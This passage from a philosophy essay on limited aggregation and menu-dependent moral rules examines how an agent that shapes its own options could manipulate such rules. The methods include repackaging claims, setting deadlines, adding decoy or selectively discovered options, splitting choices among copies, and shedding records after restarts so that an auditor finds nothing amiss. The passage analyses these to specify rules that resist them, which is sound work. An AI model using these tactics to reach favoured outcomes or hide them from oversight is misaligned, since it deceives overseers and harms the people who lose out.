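A procedure can avoid this by setting injuries against injuries first. The life and 100 injuries then remain on A's side, against nothing but headaches, and A wins. But the same two packages could also have come from merging two separate choices:

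- One life against 100 injuries, where the injuries win.
- 200 injuries against a million headaches, where the headaches win.

Merging puts the two losing groups in one package and the two winning groups in the other. The package containing the losing groups then wins, which is the second horn of the dilemma. Both readings of ARC also select this package, with a total of 2,100 for the life and the 200 injuries against 1,000 for the other package.

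### Hart's reply

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that the first horn is fatal but thinks a better procedure can avoid it. The second horn is unavoidable, but Hart considers it tolerable.

Pairing the same groups differently shows why this is unavoidable. The life beats the headaches, and 200 injuries beat 100, so the package with the life now contains both winners. Whichever package a procedure selects, then, there is one pairing in which both groups that won their separate comparisons will lose. Steuwer makes the same point in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. It seems decisive, since any limited view that accepts the stipulated strengths and cut-off must give all four separate verdicts.

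Hart argues that the second horn is tolerable because it violates only Weak Additivity. This principle says that if one group should win against a second, and a third against a fourth, then the first and third together should win against the second and fourth together. It often fails when things affect one another. A football team can win even though each of its players is weaker than the opposing player in the same position, because its players work well together. Similarly, a claim against death affects whether headaches count, so merging the groups can change which claims count as well as how many are on each side.

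That excuse does not apply to the first horn, where the agent adds more claims of the same strength to the winning side than to the losing side. The winning side's additions are therefore better in one respect and worse in none. On the second horn, one side gains stronger claims and the other gains more of them.

Horton supports the second horn with an example. An agent faces two pairs of buttons, each button saves one group, and the agent may press one in each pair. It seems to face two choices if its arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, but if they were slightly longer, it would seem to face one and could end up saving different people. Hart answers that arm length doesn't matter. The agent faces two choices if it can press either button in one pair whatever it presses in the other, and one choice if pressing a button in one pair disables a button in the other.

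This is a sensible test when the wiring is fixed. It gives much less protection against an agent that does the wiring. By loading two groups' supplies onto one truck, the agent can turn two independent choices into a single restricted one, and Hart's test then correctly tells it to treat them as one. (Horton has a further argument from risk and repeated decisions, which Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows does not depend on risk.)

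### Choosing what to match first

Whether the agent avoids the first horn depends on the order in which it matches claims. Van Gils suggests an alternative, Strongest Decides, in which the agent uses whichever matching favours the person with the strongest claim. This gives the right result in Horton's case, but it makes the first exploit possible again. When the agent adds a million headache cures to both A and B, the matching that favours the dying person sets A's headaches against B's injuries. Only B's headaches are then left to set against the dying person's claim, and they are irrelevant to it, so A wins.

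Steuwer keeps the order of Sequential Claims-Matching but adds a veto. Anyone with a strong claim can exclude a type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would leave her without help. In Horton's case the dying person can exclude the headaches, so A wins. When the agent adds a saved life to C, the headaches are on the dying person's side, so she has no reason to exclude them. When the agent adds headaches to both A and B, a veto would not help her, because B's injuries outweigh her claim even without the headaches.

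Steuwer argues that the asymmetry is justified because letting someone die for the sake of headaches trivializes her death, while counting headaches in her favour does not. Hart (2023), in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*, finds the asymmetry unfair to people with weaker claims, whose claims count only when they are useful to someone else.

Hart also shows that the veto doesn't fully escape the first horn. Restated with the numbers used here, the objection starts with a choice between B and C, which C wins because of its headaches. The agent then adds one person with a claim of 11 to B and two saved lives to C. Headaches are slightly too weak to count against a claim of 11, so that person can veto them. B now wins by 1,011 to 200, although the agent added far more to C.

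Hart's own proposal, Match by Closeness, first sets equal claims against each other, then claims of similar strength, and so on up to the limit of relevance. The side with the strongest remaining claim wins if the other side's remaining claims can't balance it. The rationale is that people who lose out deserve the best available explanation. For example, someone left paralyzed gets a better explanation if the agent was preventing other people's paralysis than if it was saving their fingers.

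The table shows how each method handles the three packages.

| Method | Headaches added to both A and B | Saved life added to C, against B | 200 injuries added to A and 100 to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before the additions | B | C | A |
| Anchor by Competition | A | C | A |
| Anchor by Strength | B | B | A |
| Sequential Claims-Matching | B | C | C |
| Strongest Decides | A | C | A |
| Steuwer's veto | B | C | A |
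| Match by Closeness | B | C | A |

Match by Closeness also selects C in Hart's objection to the veto, so it is the most promising of these methods. It still needs a definition of closeness. An injury at 10 is closer to a headache at 0.1 if the agent compares differences, but closer to a death at 100 if it compares ratios. Hart's examples sort claims into levels, each half as strong as the one above, which amounts to using ratios.

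Even then, a claim can be equally close to a stronger claim and a weaker one. Hart considers matching the strongest of these claims first or the weakest first, finds no decisive reason to prefer either, and recommends choosing one policy and keeping to it. Keeping to one policy matters a good deal when an agent packs its own options, because the agent could otherwise pick whichever policy gave the verdict it wanted in each case.

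None of the methods in the table stops an agent from making a losing option win by adding one person with a strong claim to it. B loses to C, but if the agent adds one person with a claim of 11 to B and nothing to C, B wins under every method. Limited aggregation requires the agent to help that person rather than cure any number of headaches, but choosing B also helps the 100 injured people, who would otherwise have lost.

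### Breaking ties

Matching also allows a kind of manipulation that ARC does not. Suppose two people are dying, the agent can save only one, and one of them is a customer of the company that runs the agent. Under ARC they tie, and the tie remains if saving the customer also cures a third person's headache. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, the two dying people's claims cancel out, the headache is the only claim left, and the agent must save the customer. Frances Kamm used a similar case, with a sore throat, to argue that something so trivial should not decide who lives, and Steuwer's veto preserves the tie in such cases.

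Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, proposes a different hybrid with two cut-offs. Competing relevance is the strength a claim needs to help outweigh another claim. Anchoring relevance, which Hart sets lower, is the strength it needs to help break a tie between stronger claims. The claims of a hundred people who would each lose a hand could then break a tie between saving one person's life and saving another's, although they could not outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death.

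Suppose the second cut-off is a five-hundredth. The headache has only a thousandth of the strength of a claim against death, so it can no longer determine which of the two dying people is saved. A claim of 0.2 would be strong enough, so the agent would have to find someone with a slightly worse complaint to add to the customer's rescue.

The second cut-off also depends on which claim the others are compared with. Hart's definition compares a claim with the strongest claim it competes with, but the argument for the definition refers to the strongest claim overall. The difference matters when the agent adds a saved life to C. If the agent matches claims by ratio, the life balances ten of B's injuries, the headaches outweigh the rest, and only headaches remain. They are strong enough to decide for C if they are compared with the injuries they competed with, but too weak if they are compared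 with the death that C would prevent, and the result is then a tie. On that second reading, adding a saved life to C would once again weaken the case for choosing it.

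## Dividing one decision into several

An agent can change the menu before it applies the rule. It can let an option lapse, destroy it, or settle part of the question now and the rest later. If the agent had merely left the option off its considered menu, the option would still exist and an auditor could find it. But if the option is gone by the time the agent compares the others, an auditor who checks the considered menu against the feasible one at that point will find that they match.

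### An option that expires

Take the cycle of A (save one life), B (prevent 100 serious injuries) and C (cure a million headaches), with the same strengths as before (100, 10 and 0.1). Both ARC with global relevance and Mann's rule select B from the full menu. Suppose the dying person has an hour to live, but the agent can still prevent the injuries or cure the headaches tomorrow. The agent then has to choose A now or lose it.

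Decision theorists distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute ways of choosing in a sequence like this:

- A naive agent picks the best option on its current menu and chooses afresh at each step. It plans on B, so it lets A lapse. Tomorrow it faces only B and C, and it cures the headaches, by 100,000 to 1,000.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices. It knows that if it waits it will end up with C, so its real choice today is between A and C. It saves the life.
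- A resolute agent plans on B and carries the plan out tomorrow, even though C would win a fresh comparison.

All three agents accept the same pairwise verdicts. The naive agent doesn't choose headaches over a life at either step, but it still lets someone die and then cures headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid.

Foresight saves the dying person here, but only because A expires first.

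| Option that expires first | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | B | B | B |
| C | B | C | B |

In a cycle of three, a sophisticated agent always takes whichever option expires first, because that option beats the winner of the remaining pair. If the agent sets the deadlines itself, it can therefore get whichever outcome it likes. To cure the headaches (C), it could book the clinic for this morning and leave the ambulance and the operating theatre for the afternoon. This morning it would compare C with B, the option it would choose in the afternoon, and it would pick C even though it could still save the dying person.

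An agent can get the same control without deadlines by deciding in rounds. If it compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. The option added last wins each time, and the agent's record would show that it had considered all three.

### Many small risks

Dividing a decision can matter even when no option expires. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from risky decisions that no adequate form of limited aggregation is possible. This argument is separate from Horton's dilemma about merging groups. Wu's slightly modified version uses three cases, in which a "zillion" stands for some enormous number.

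1. You can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else will die. It seems that you should snap. People take such risks whenever they drive to a shop to buy someone an aspirin.
2. You can cure a zillion headaches by snapping your fingers, but one random member of another group of a zillion people will die. Supporters of limited aggregation think you should not snap.
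3. You walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket at random and its holder, if it has one, dies.

Pressing any single button in the corridor seems just like snapping in the first case, so you may press each one. But pressing them all has the same result as snapping in the second case, which the view forbids. Horton concludes that the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation.

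Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had already described a similar conflict using specific numbers. In the example, someone has swallowed poison. One antidote will certainly save the victim but leave a headache. Another cures the headache too, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If you may give the riskier antidote to one person, it seems you may give it to the next, and so on. Across a billion people, you would expect to cure 999,999,999 headaches and let one person die. The chance that nobody dies is about 37 per cent after a billion cases and below one in 20,000 after ten billion.

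An agent that wanted to cure headaches even if one person died as a result could exploit this by replacing one forbidden act with a billion permitted ones. An obvious response, from Derek Parfit, is that one may not ignore a tiny chance if one will take it very many times. Dougherty replies with the case of someone who has left home and wonders whether the gas is still on. Whether to go back on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's risk and inconvenience, not on what the person did last week. This seems right where the risks are independent, as they are with the antidotes. But it doesn't resolve the conflict, and Dougherty takes no position on which judgement to give up.

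Another response is to permit the second case. On an *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Nobody in the second case faces more than a one-in-a-zillion risk, so nobody has a claim strong enough to make the headaches irrelevant. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) defends a variant of this view against Horton. A particular person who will certainly die without help has a powerful complaint at being abandoned, but if nobody knows who will die, no individual has such a complaint.

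If that is correct, the agent gains nothing by dividing the act, because the undivided act was already permissible. Dougherty thinks this view permits too much. Suppose a billion people have been poisoned, and an agent can make either a billion vials that only save lives or one fewer vial of a kind that also cures headaches. If the agent makes the second kind, a giant roulette wheel decides who goes without. The second choice is in everybody's interest beforehand if the risk is small enough, but Dougherty finds it plainly wrong. A further difficulty arises if the agent controls what it knows, because an agent that must save a named person but may let an unnamed one die has a reason not to learn the name.

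### The same conflict without risk

Wu shows that the problem would remain even with a perfect account of risk. Wu's example uses three verdicts from Horton's *Always Aggregate*: saving 20 arms takes priority over saving one life, saving 20 fingers over saving one arm, and saving one life over saving any number of fingers. A rescuer knows on Monday that she will face three choices, each between two islands, and nobody lives on more than one island.

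| Day | Wins the day's comparison | Loses the day's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

The rescuer saves exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers by following the rule each day as by breaking it each day. If the rescuer had to choose once between the two totals, any plausible form of limited aggregation would select the larger one.

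Wu concludes that the problem is with the principles that connect single choices to series of choices. Horton's argument needs three of these principles. The first is that a choice within a series has the same moral status as an identical choice made on its own. The second is that if each choice in a series is permissible, so is the series. The third is that if a series is permissible, it is also permissible to choose its final outcome over the alternative in a single decision. Some versions of the argument replace "permissible" with "required" in some or all of these places, and Wu gives a counterexample to each version.

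Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, even when one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday you may take plain tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday plain coffee over tea with a dollar. Yet you would never choose tea and coffee over tea, coffee and two dollars. Or suppose you could repeatedly spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by suffering one more second of it yourself. You should accept each extra second, but morality doesn't require you to accept decades of them. (Wu's calculation uses 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, but a longer series would reach decades.) The last counterexample adapts Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. You receive $10,000 each time you turn up a machine that causes you pain by one barely noticeable step. Every turn looks worthwhile, but a thousand of them would leave you with $10 million and excruciating pain,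 which you should refuse.

These cases show that the principles have exceptions, but they are weaker evidence that the island case is one. The drinks and the shocks all go to one person, and in the case of the extra seconds the person choosing makes the sacrifice. In the island case, the rescuer sacrifices nothing and other people go without help.

### Single steps or whole plans

Wu also offers an explanation of why the principles fail. An agent who takes what Wu calls the Immediate Perspective judges each choice by its effects, including its effects on later options. An agent who takes the Planning Perspective compares the outcomes of every available series of choices and picks a series that leads to one of the best outcomes. Horton's principles all hold only if both perspectives govern the same decision. If pairwise verdicts never form a cycle and the series is finite, the two perspectives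 permit the same courses of action. A utilitarian therefore never has to choose between the perspectives, but a supporter of limited aggregation does.

Each has something in its favor. Nothing the rescuer does on Monday affects the people on Wednesday's islands, or the rescuer's ability to help them, so it is hard to see how they could provide a reason for Monday's choice. Wu compares them to David Attenborough, whose lunch next Sunday gives you no reason to do anything today if you can improve it only on Sunday. But suppose a friend asks you today to promise not to improve the lunch. The lunch then seems to give you a reason to refuse, even though you could still improve it after promising. Monday's choice may similarly affect the reasons the rescuer will have later in the week.

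Horton objects to both perspectives. Suppose the rescuer could also save all three losing groups at once on Monday, or all three winning groups. The Immediate Perspective would then require it to save the losing groups, although without these options it would have to save the winning groups one by one. Under the Planning Perspective, a rescuer with a weak heart who may die after Monday should save the 40 arms, but one who will live to Wednesday should save the two lives. It seems absurd that the rescuer's health should decide this. Wu answers that each objection relies on the intuitions behind the other perspective, so supporters of limited aggregation should choose one perspective and stop worrying about the objections to it.

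That is a good defence of limited aggregation as a theory, but it helps less if someone has to specify the rule for an agent that arranges its own decisions. Under the Immediate Perspective, an agent that prefers the people in the winning groups keeps the three days separate, and one that prefers the others looks for a way to rescue them together. The agent can then do on purpose what Horton's first objection describes.

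The Planning Perspective does better with an option that expires. At the outset, the agent can take A, wait and do B, or wait and do C. The rule selects waiting and doing B. If the agent destroys A in the meantime, it has still only carried out one of the plans it already compared, so it gains no permission to do C. Applying the rule to whole plans therefore prevents the agent from gaining permissions by destroying options, provided that it compares the plans before destroying anything and keeps to the result.

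A drawback of keeping to it is that tomorrow the agent must prevent 100 injuries and leave a million headaches uncured because of someone who can no longer be saved. Voorhoeve's appeal to respect gives this some support, since an agent that let a person die and then cured headaches would, over the two days, have put the headaches ahead of the life.

Whole plans do not remove cycles, however, and the island case contains one that Wu does not mention. Wu takes the Planning Perspective to require saving the three losing groups, which is right if the only alternative is to save the three winning groups. But three choices between two islands make eight plans. Start with the plan of saving all the losing groups:

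1. Change only Monday's choice. The people on the other days' islands fare the same under both plans, so they have nothing at stake, and 40 arms beat two lives. The new plan wins.
2. Change Tuesday's choice as well. The new plan wins again, because 1,600 fingers beat 80 arms.
3. Change Wednesday's choice too. One life beats 3,200 fingers, so this plan beats the previous one.
4. The agent would now save all three winning groups, and this plan loses to the one it started with.

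Each of the eight plans loses to at least one other. A plan that includes a losing group on some day loses to the plan that differs only on that day, and the one plan that includes no losing group loses at step 4. So the agent still needs a rule for choosing from a cycle. Suppose a life has strength 100, an arm 10 and a finger 1, the cut-off is a twentieth, and each claim is measured against the strongest claim on the other side. Mann's rule then has the agent save the 40 arms on Monday, the 80 arms on Tuesday and the one life on Wednesday, which is neither of the two plans that Wu discusses. That result seems respectable, but the number of plans grows quickly. Twenty choices between two options make 1,048,576 plans, and every extra plan could act as a decoy.

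### Restarts, copies and new information

Neither Horton nor Wu considers an agent that someone can restart or copy. The Planning Perspective is harder to apply to such an agent than to a rescuer with a weak heart, because it is less clear where the agent's plans begin and end.

If operators restart the agent after A has lapsed and it remembers nothing, it will apply the rule to the plans it has, B and C, and so choose C and cure the headaches. To choose B, it needs a record of the original menu, the plan it selected and how A lapsed. An instruction to do B would not be enough, because if the dying person had died before anyone could have helped, A would never have been a real option and C would be correct. An agent that prefers C also has a reason to lose the record, or to treat each morning as the start of a new plan.

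The same problem arises when an agent divides its choices among copies of itself. Suppose an agent makes three copies and gives each copy one day's choice between islands. Each copy's plan has only one step, so together they save the three winning groups, just as a single agent would on the Immediate Perspective. A billion copies could likewise each give one person the riskier antidote. To prevent this, the copies would have to work out a joint plan and each do its part, even when another option would win the comparison that copy faces.

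The designer then has to decide whose choices belong to the joint plan. If it covers everyone who ever takes a small risk for someone else's benefit, it could rule out ordinary kindnesses that Dougherty wants to permit, such as driving a friend to the airport. *Risks and Weak Aggregation* (2020) suggests a narrower boundary. A policy-maker who merely affirms that people's individual choices are permissible need not take a new, social view of the risks, but one who regulates to deal with an emergent problem should assess the regulation as her own act. An operator who launches a billion copies does more than affirm choices that other people would have made anyway, so it seems reasonable to assess the launch as one decision.

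New information is harder to accommodate, because an agent that never revised its plan would be dangerous in other ways. A plan can specify in advance what to do in each foreseeable situation, but it can't cover everything. Suppose the agent lets A lapse in order to do B, and then learns that only five people face serious injury. With the correct facts, A would have beaten both B and C, but A is no longer available. On the original menu, ARC with global relevance would have put B second, ahead of C by 50 to nothing, because the headaches were irrelevant. A fresh comparison of B and C favours C, by 100,000 to 50. Mann's rule would have selected A as the unbeaten option, and it doesn't rank the rest. The specification therefore has to cover what the agent should do when the right plan is no longer possible. Choosing B would at least ensure that an agent that wanted C gained nothing from a convenient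 mistake.

Sometimes the agent knows in advance that any information it receives will reverse its plan. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a ship carrying medicine near three islands. On one island a single person will die without it, on another 1,000 people will each lose an arm, and on the third a million people will each lose a finger. These harms form a cycle like that of A, B and C. In dense fog, the captain knows only that one island is close, another is further off and the third is out of reach. There are three equally likely possibilities:

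| Closer island | More remote island | Out of reach | Limited aggregation selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life | 1,000 arms | A million fingers | The arms |
| 1,000 arms | A million fingers | One life | The fingers |
| A million fingers | One life | 1,000 arms | The life |

In each case the captain should head for the more remote island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy the captain adopts, and heading for the closer island would spare the people there a stressful delay. That policy is therefore better from each islander's point of view.

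Kowalczyk shows that the verdict depends on how the rule handles uncertainty. The ship goes to the closer island if the captain works out each person's expected harm before deciding which harms are relevant, but to the more remote one if the captain decides relevance separately for each possible position and then takes an average. On the first method, the captain sets out for the closer island and has to turn round as soon as the fog lifts, whatever comes into view, so a captain who can choose when to look can choose which island to visit. Committing to the original plan would prevent this and give every islander better prospects, but it would also commit the captain to sailing past a dying person to save fingers whenever the fingers were closer.

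## Telling manipulation from a legitimate response to new options

Whoever specifies a menu-dependent rule has to distinguish manipulation from a legitimate response to new options, because the rule is meant to give a different verdict when the options really change. A ship's log, for example, might be the same whether the captain changed course because the fog had lifted, which is a response to new information, or chose when to look in order to reach a favoured island, which is manipulation of the rule.

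### Why a new option can change the old ones

As before, A saves one life, B prevents 100 serious injuries and C cures a million headaches. ARC switches from C to B when A is added to the menu. Voorhoeve defends this by arguing that C is then a different option, because choosing it now means leaving someone to die whom the agent could have saved. Mann rejects ARC's treatment of larger menus but finds this reply to the charge of inconsistency convincing.

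Parfit (1996) discusses a general form of this idea, a "Deontic Claim" that Boonin-Vail defends in a debate about population ethics. The claim is that whether one choice is morally better than another may depend on which other choices are possible. Tomlin's utilitarian also relies on this claim when choosing among Ada, Ben and Cleo. Tomlin concludes that supporters of ARC and of its rivals disagree about which facts matter morally, and that neither side can accuse the other of breaking a rule of logic.

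Utilitarian verdicts can also change when the options change, but that is less reassuring about ARC when the agent creates the options. If only Ada and Ben are candidates for a good, the utilitarian gives it to Ada. If Cleo is a candidate too, giving it to Ada would make Cleo miserable, so Ben gets it. An agent that favoured Ben would have to make Cleo a real candidate who minded losing, because adding her name to a private list would not upset her. Under ARC, the verdict can change even if nobody feels the difference between the two versions of C. The dying person may be unconscious, and the people with headaches may never hear of her. Unless ARC counts only real options, the agent can change the verdict by editing a list.

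Voorhoeve also appeals to respect for the dying person to explain why her claim rules out curing the headaches even if the agent does not save her. Mann objects that respect may only require giving the headaches no weight against her own claim. This objection has more force if the agent itself added option A. In Mann's terms, a reason is disabled when the circumstances make it count for nothing, whereas an outweighed reason still counts for something. It is hard to describe an agent as respecting the dying person if it adds A to disable the headaches, because it uses her claim to settle a dispute between other people and then lets her die.

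So the defence of menu-dependence partly succeeds. ARC's verdicts are no less consistent if the agent created the menu, but the defence only justifies choosing from a given menu, not changing it.

### What Sen's examples can justify

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds a single apple, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her behaviour violates contraction consistency because she refuses an apple from the smaller menu that she would take from the larger one, but it isn't odd once we know that she follows a norm against taking the last apple.

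In the other example, a guest accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The menu matters here because the guest learns about the acquaintance from it. An agent that creates its own options cannot justify its choices this way. If the guest adds "take cocaine" to her own list of things to do, she learns nothing about the acquaintance.

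Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of prohibitions, each of which forbids choosing a particular option from a particular menu. The agent then picks the best of the permitted options according to a fixed ranking. They don't discuss ARC, but its verdicts on A, B and C fit their model. Rank C above B and B above A, and forbid C whenever A is available:

- From A and B, the agent picks B.
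- From B and C, it picks C.
- From A and C, it picks A, because the norm forbids C.
- From all three, it picks B, the better of the two options that the norm permits.

An ordinary ranking and one norm therefore produce an apparently cyclic pattern. In this model, an agent manipulates the outcome by adding or removing A, which changes whether the norm applies but not the ranking.

Any pattern of choices can fit the model, though, because Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on norms. A norm could forbid everything except what the agent chose, so an agent could excuse any reversal by inventing such a norm afterwards. The defence is convincing only if someone states the norm before the agent chooses and gives a reason for it that doesn't depend on the verdict.

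### Four ways to add an option

In the apple example, a guest who wants the last apple might look for a way round the norm against taking it. She might find a second apple under a napkin or fetch one from the kitchen. Either would leave an apple for the next guest, which is presumably the point of the norm. She might instead put a wax apple in the basket, or a real one that she plans to take home before anyone else can eat it. She would then comply with the norm's wording, but the next guest would get nothing.

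Similar differences arise with competing claims. In the earlier choice, P prevents 1,000 serious injuries, while Q prevents 999 and cures a million headaches. Under global relevance, ARC requires Q when these are the only options, but it requires P once the agent also has the option of saving a life.

| How the life-saving option joins the menu | What has changed | Status of the headaches under ARC |
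|---|---|---|
| The agent discovers a patient it could have saved all along | Only the agent's knowledge | They were irrelevant before the discovery too |
| The agent makes a rescue possible, for example by repairing an ambulance | The patient now has a claim | They become irrelevant |
| The agent lists a rescue that cannot succeed | Nothing | They still count, and the agent has misapplied the rule |
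| The agent adds a real rescue solely to silence the headaches | The agent's knowledge or the patient's claim | They are irrelevant, whatever the agent's purpose |

Discovery looks like the clearest case of a legitimate response. If Voorhoeve is right, the agent ought to look for people it could save, and its earlier verdict for Q was a mistake. But an agent can discover options selectively. Suppose it faces 100 choices like this one, and in each a thorough search would turn up a patient it could save. The agent favours one group, which would benefit from P in 50 of the choices and from Q in the other 50. If it always searches, it chooses P every time and the group benefits in 50 choices. If it searches only when the group would benefit from P, it chooses Q in the rest, and the group benefits in all 100. Every option it adds is real, and no single choice would look suspicious.

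Making a rescue possible is normally good. Before the repair, nobody could help the patient, so she had no claim. If the agent repairs the ambulance and then chooses P, she is no worse off than before, but a million people keep their headaches. But an agent that can repair the ambulance could have planned from the start to repair it and then save her. If ARC applies to whole plans, her claim already counted and the headaches were already irrelevant, so the repair doesn't change which claims count.

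Listing an impossible rescue as an option is an error whether or not the agent intends it. A real option added solely to stop other people's claims from counting is harder to deal with, because only its purpose distinguishes it from an honest discovery or a useful repair.

### Intention, feasibility and complaints

Even if purpose distinguishes manipulation from a legitimate response, the agent's intention seems a poor test. Suppose two agents find the same patient, one hoping to save her and the other hoping to silence the headaches. They now face the same people with the same claims, and it is hard to see why they should help different groups. Some philosophers working on the ethics of harming think that an agent's mental states determine whether it harms someone as a means, and so potentially whether it acts permissibly. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary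 Permissibility?*, calls such views notoriously fraught. A test based on intention would also miss an agent that searches selectively out of habit.

Intention is more useful as evidence about the agent than as a test of a particular option. If an agent adds options to silence people, nobody should trust the next menu it writes. A better test of an option is whether the agent would have added it even if it had made no difference to the verdict on the other options. The test applies to habits as well as plans, and the selective searcher above fails it.

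Requiring options to be feasible rules out the impossible rescue, but not the option of treating a real patient whom the agent has no intention of helping. It is also unclear how far feasibility extends. Daniel Hausman objects that supporters of ARC must condemn public health systems, all of which treat minor ailments while some people die for lack of treatment. Voorhoeve replies that a cold occasionally becomes a life-threatening lung infection, so treating colds can satisfy relevant claims. He also suggests that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case covering them may take nothing from the dying. He contrasts this with Oregon's Medicaid programme for poor people in 1990, whose budget was unlikely to grow in this way. Officials there recommended, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, giving tooth capping priority over appendicitis treatment,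 which outraged the public.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the verdict depend on where one budget ends and another begins. An agent that runs a dental service could say it has no life-saving options. But if it could transfer its funds to a hospital, it does have some, and perhaps no toothache should ever count. Whoever decides which transfers are feasible therefore helps determine which options are on the menu.

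A third test is whether the people affected could reasonably complain. The million people who keep their headaches could say that the agent would have cured them if it hadn't added the option of a rescue it never carried out. But they lose just as much if the agent discovers the patient honestly, so their loss doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

Added options can also create complaints. Otsuka imagines that you will adopt twins who have not yet been conceived. On one option, Ann lives to 71 and Beth to 50. On another, Beth lives to 70 and Cathy to 50. Otsuka thinks you should choose the second, because on the first Beth could complain of losing 20 years, whereas on the second Cathy could not have lived any longer and Ann would never exist to complain. If there were a third option, on which Cathy lives to 69 and a fourth child, Dana, lives to 50, Cathy could complain about dying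 at 50 on the second option almost as strongly as Beth could on the first. Otsuka would therefore switch to the first option, which also contains slightly more life in total. An agent that wanted Ann to exist could thus justify the first option by adding the third, with no intention of choosing it.

An added option can also remove a complaint. Harney and Khawaja point out that if a worse alternative weakens a complaint, someone who dies at 50 but could have lived to 70 may have no complaint if another option would have let her live only a year. She loses 20 years compared with the best option but gains 49 compared with the worst. One could cap the weakening so that her complaint never vanishes, but it might still become very small.

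The agent should therefore judge an addition by comparing what people would have received with and without it, rather than by the complaints that arise on the enlarged menu. It should then ask how it could justify the addition to those who lost out. If it discovered the patient, it can tell them that they would have been cured only because it had overlooked someone. If the rescue was impossible, it has no justification to offer. If the agent made the rescue possible, its justification depends on whether it had a reason to do so apart from the effect on those who lost out.

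### Building a worse alternative to gain a permission

The ethics of harming offers a parallel. Suppose a trolley is about to kill five strangers. If an agent can save them only by turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill one man, most people think the agent may turn it. If the agent can save them only by throwing the man at the trolley, which would paralyse him, most people think the agent may not, although paralysis is the lesser harm. But if the agent can do either, it seems that the agent may throw him and may no longer turn the trolley. Frances Kamm, who introduced cases of this kind, uses the term *secondary permissibility* for the way the option of killing the man makes it permissible to paralyse him.

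Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, sets out an explanation that draws on earlier work by Graham. Turning the trolley kills the man as a side effect of saving the five, while hurling him uses his body as the means. Two conditions then apply:

- *Proportionality*: the harm must not be too large, given the good it achieves and the way in which it achieves it. Paralysing the man as a means fails this condition, and killing him as a side effect meets it.
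- *Necessity*: there must be no less harmful way of achieving the same good, apart from ways that proportionality rules out.

On this explanation, a harm that fails the proportionality condition is still allowed if it replaces a greater harm to the same person, and that greater harm would meet the condition and achieve the same good. Hurling the man is then permissible, and turning the trolley becomes unnecessary.

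Neither Pummer nor Graham asks whether an agent may build the worse alternative. Suppose the agent can only hurl the man, which would paralyse him, or leave him alone. To give itself a way to kill him, it lays a side track to where he is standing. If the mere availability of a deadlier option is enough to justify paralysing him, the agent may now do so. That can't be right if the agent would otherwise have left him alone.

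The man has more protection under Pummer's own theory, on which hurling him is permissible because of his contrastive consent. He might say, "Don't harm me, but if you're going to, hurl me rather than turn the trolley onto me." In saying this he does not consent to being harmed, just as telling an intruder to take off his shoes does not invite him in. If the man refuses even this much, the agent may turn the trolley but not hurl him. If he is unconscious, it is enough that he would have agreed.

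Pummer also suggests a limit, inspired by Kerah Gordon-Solmon's work. If the agent would otherwise leave the man unharmed, his preference for paralysis over death arguably doesn't permit it to hurl him. The permission then depends on what the agent would otherwise do, whereas Kamm lets it depend on what the agent could do. Pummer's limit seems the right response to the side track. An agent that would never turn the trolley doesn't gain permission to hurl the man by laying the track. An agent that would otherwise lay the track and kill the man to save the five could already have done so, and by hurling him it spares his life.

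An agent that controls its own dispositions could get around the limit by programming itself to turn the trolley whenever it does not hurl the man. He would then have every reason to prefer being hurled, but his consent would resemble that of someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint. People don't usually think such consent gives the robber permission to take the wallet, and the same should hold for an agent that created the danger to obtain the man's consent.

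Graham denies that contrastive consent is necessary. People hardly ever express such consent, and if the man had no preference between the two harms, the agent could surely choose the one that harms him less. Graham thinks that, at most, the man must not actively prefer to be killed, and even that preference would not count if hurling him would only break his arm.

Graham also rejects the idea that harming someone as a means is in itself worse than harming someone as a side effect. Suppose a trolley will break a stranger's toe. An agent can prevent this either by turning the trolley onto one person, killing them, or by throwing another person at it, paralysing them. Both would be wrong, but a conscientious agent that had to do one of them would paralyse rather than kill. Graham thinks the same preference would hold if each act had only a tiny chance of causing its harm.

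Graham's point about indifference is persuasive, since it would be strange to kill a man because he had expressed no view. But almost everyone prefers paralysis to death, so a condition about preferences would rarely stop an agent that had laid a side track. Pummer's limit would stop such an agent, and one can accept it without accepting that consent is necessary.

### Applying the limit to competing claims

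Suppose we judge each option only against what the agent would do if that option were unavailable. Without P, the agent would choose Q, and Q beats P once the headaches count. The decoy option of saving the life no longer affects the choice between P and Q, because the agent would not have saved the life in either case.

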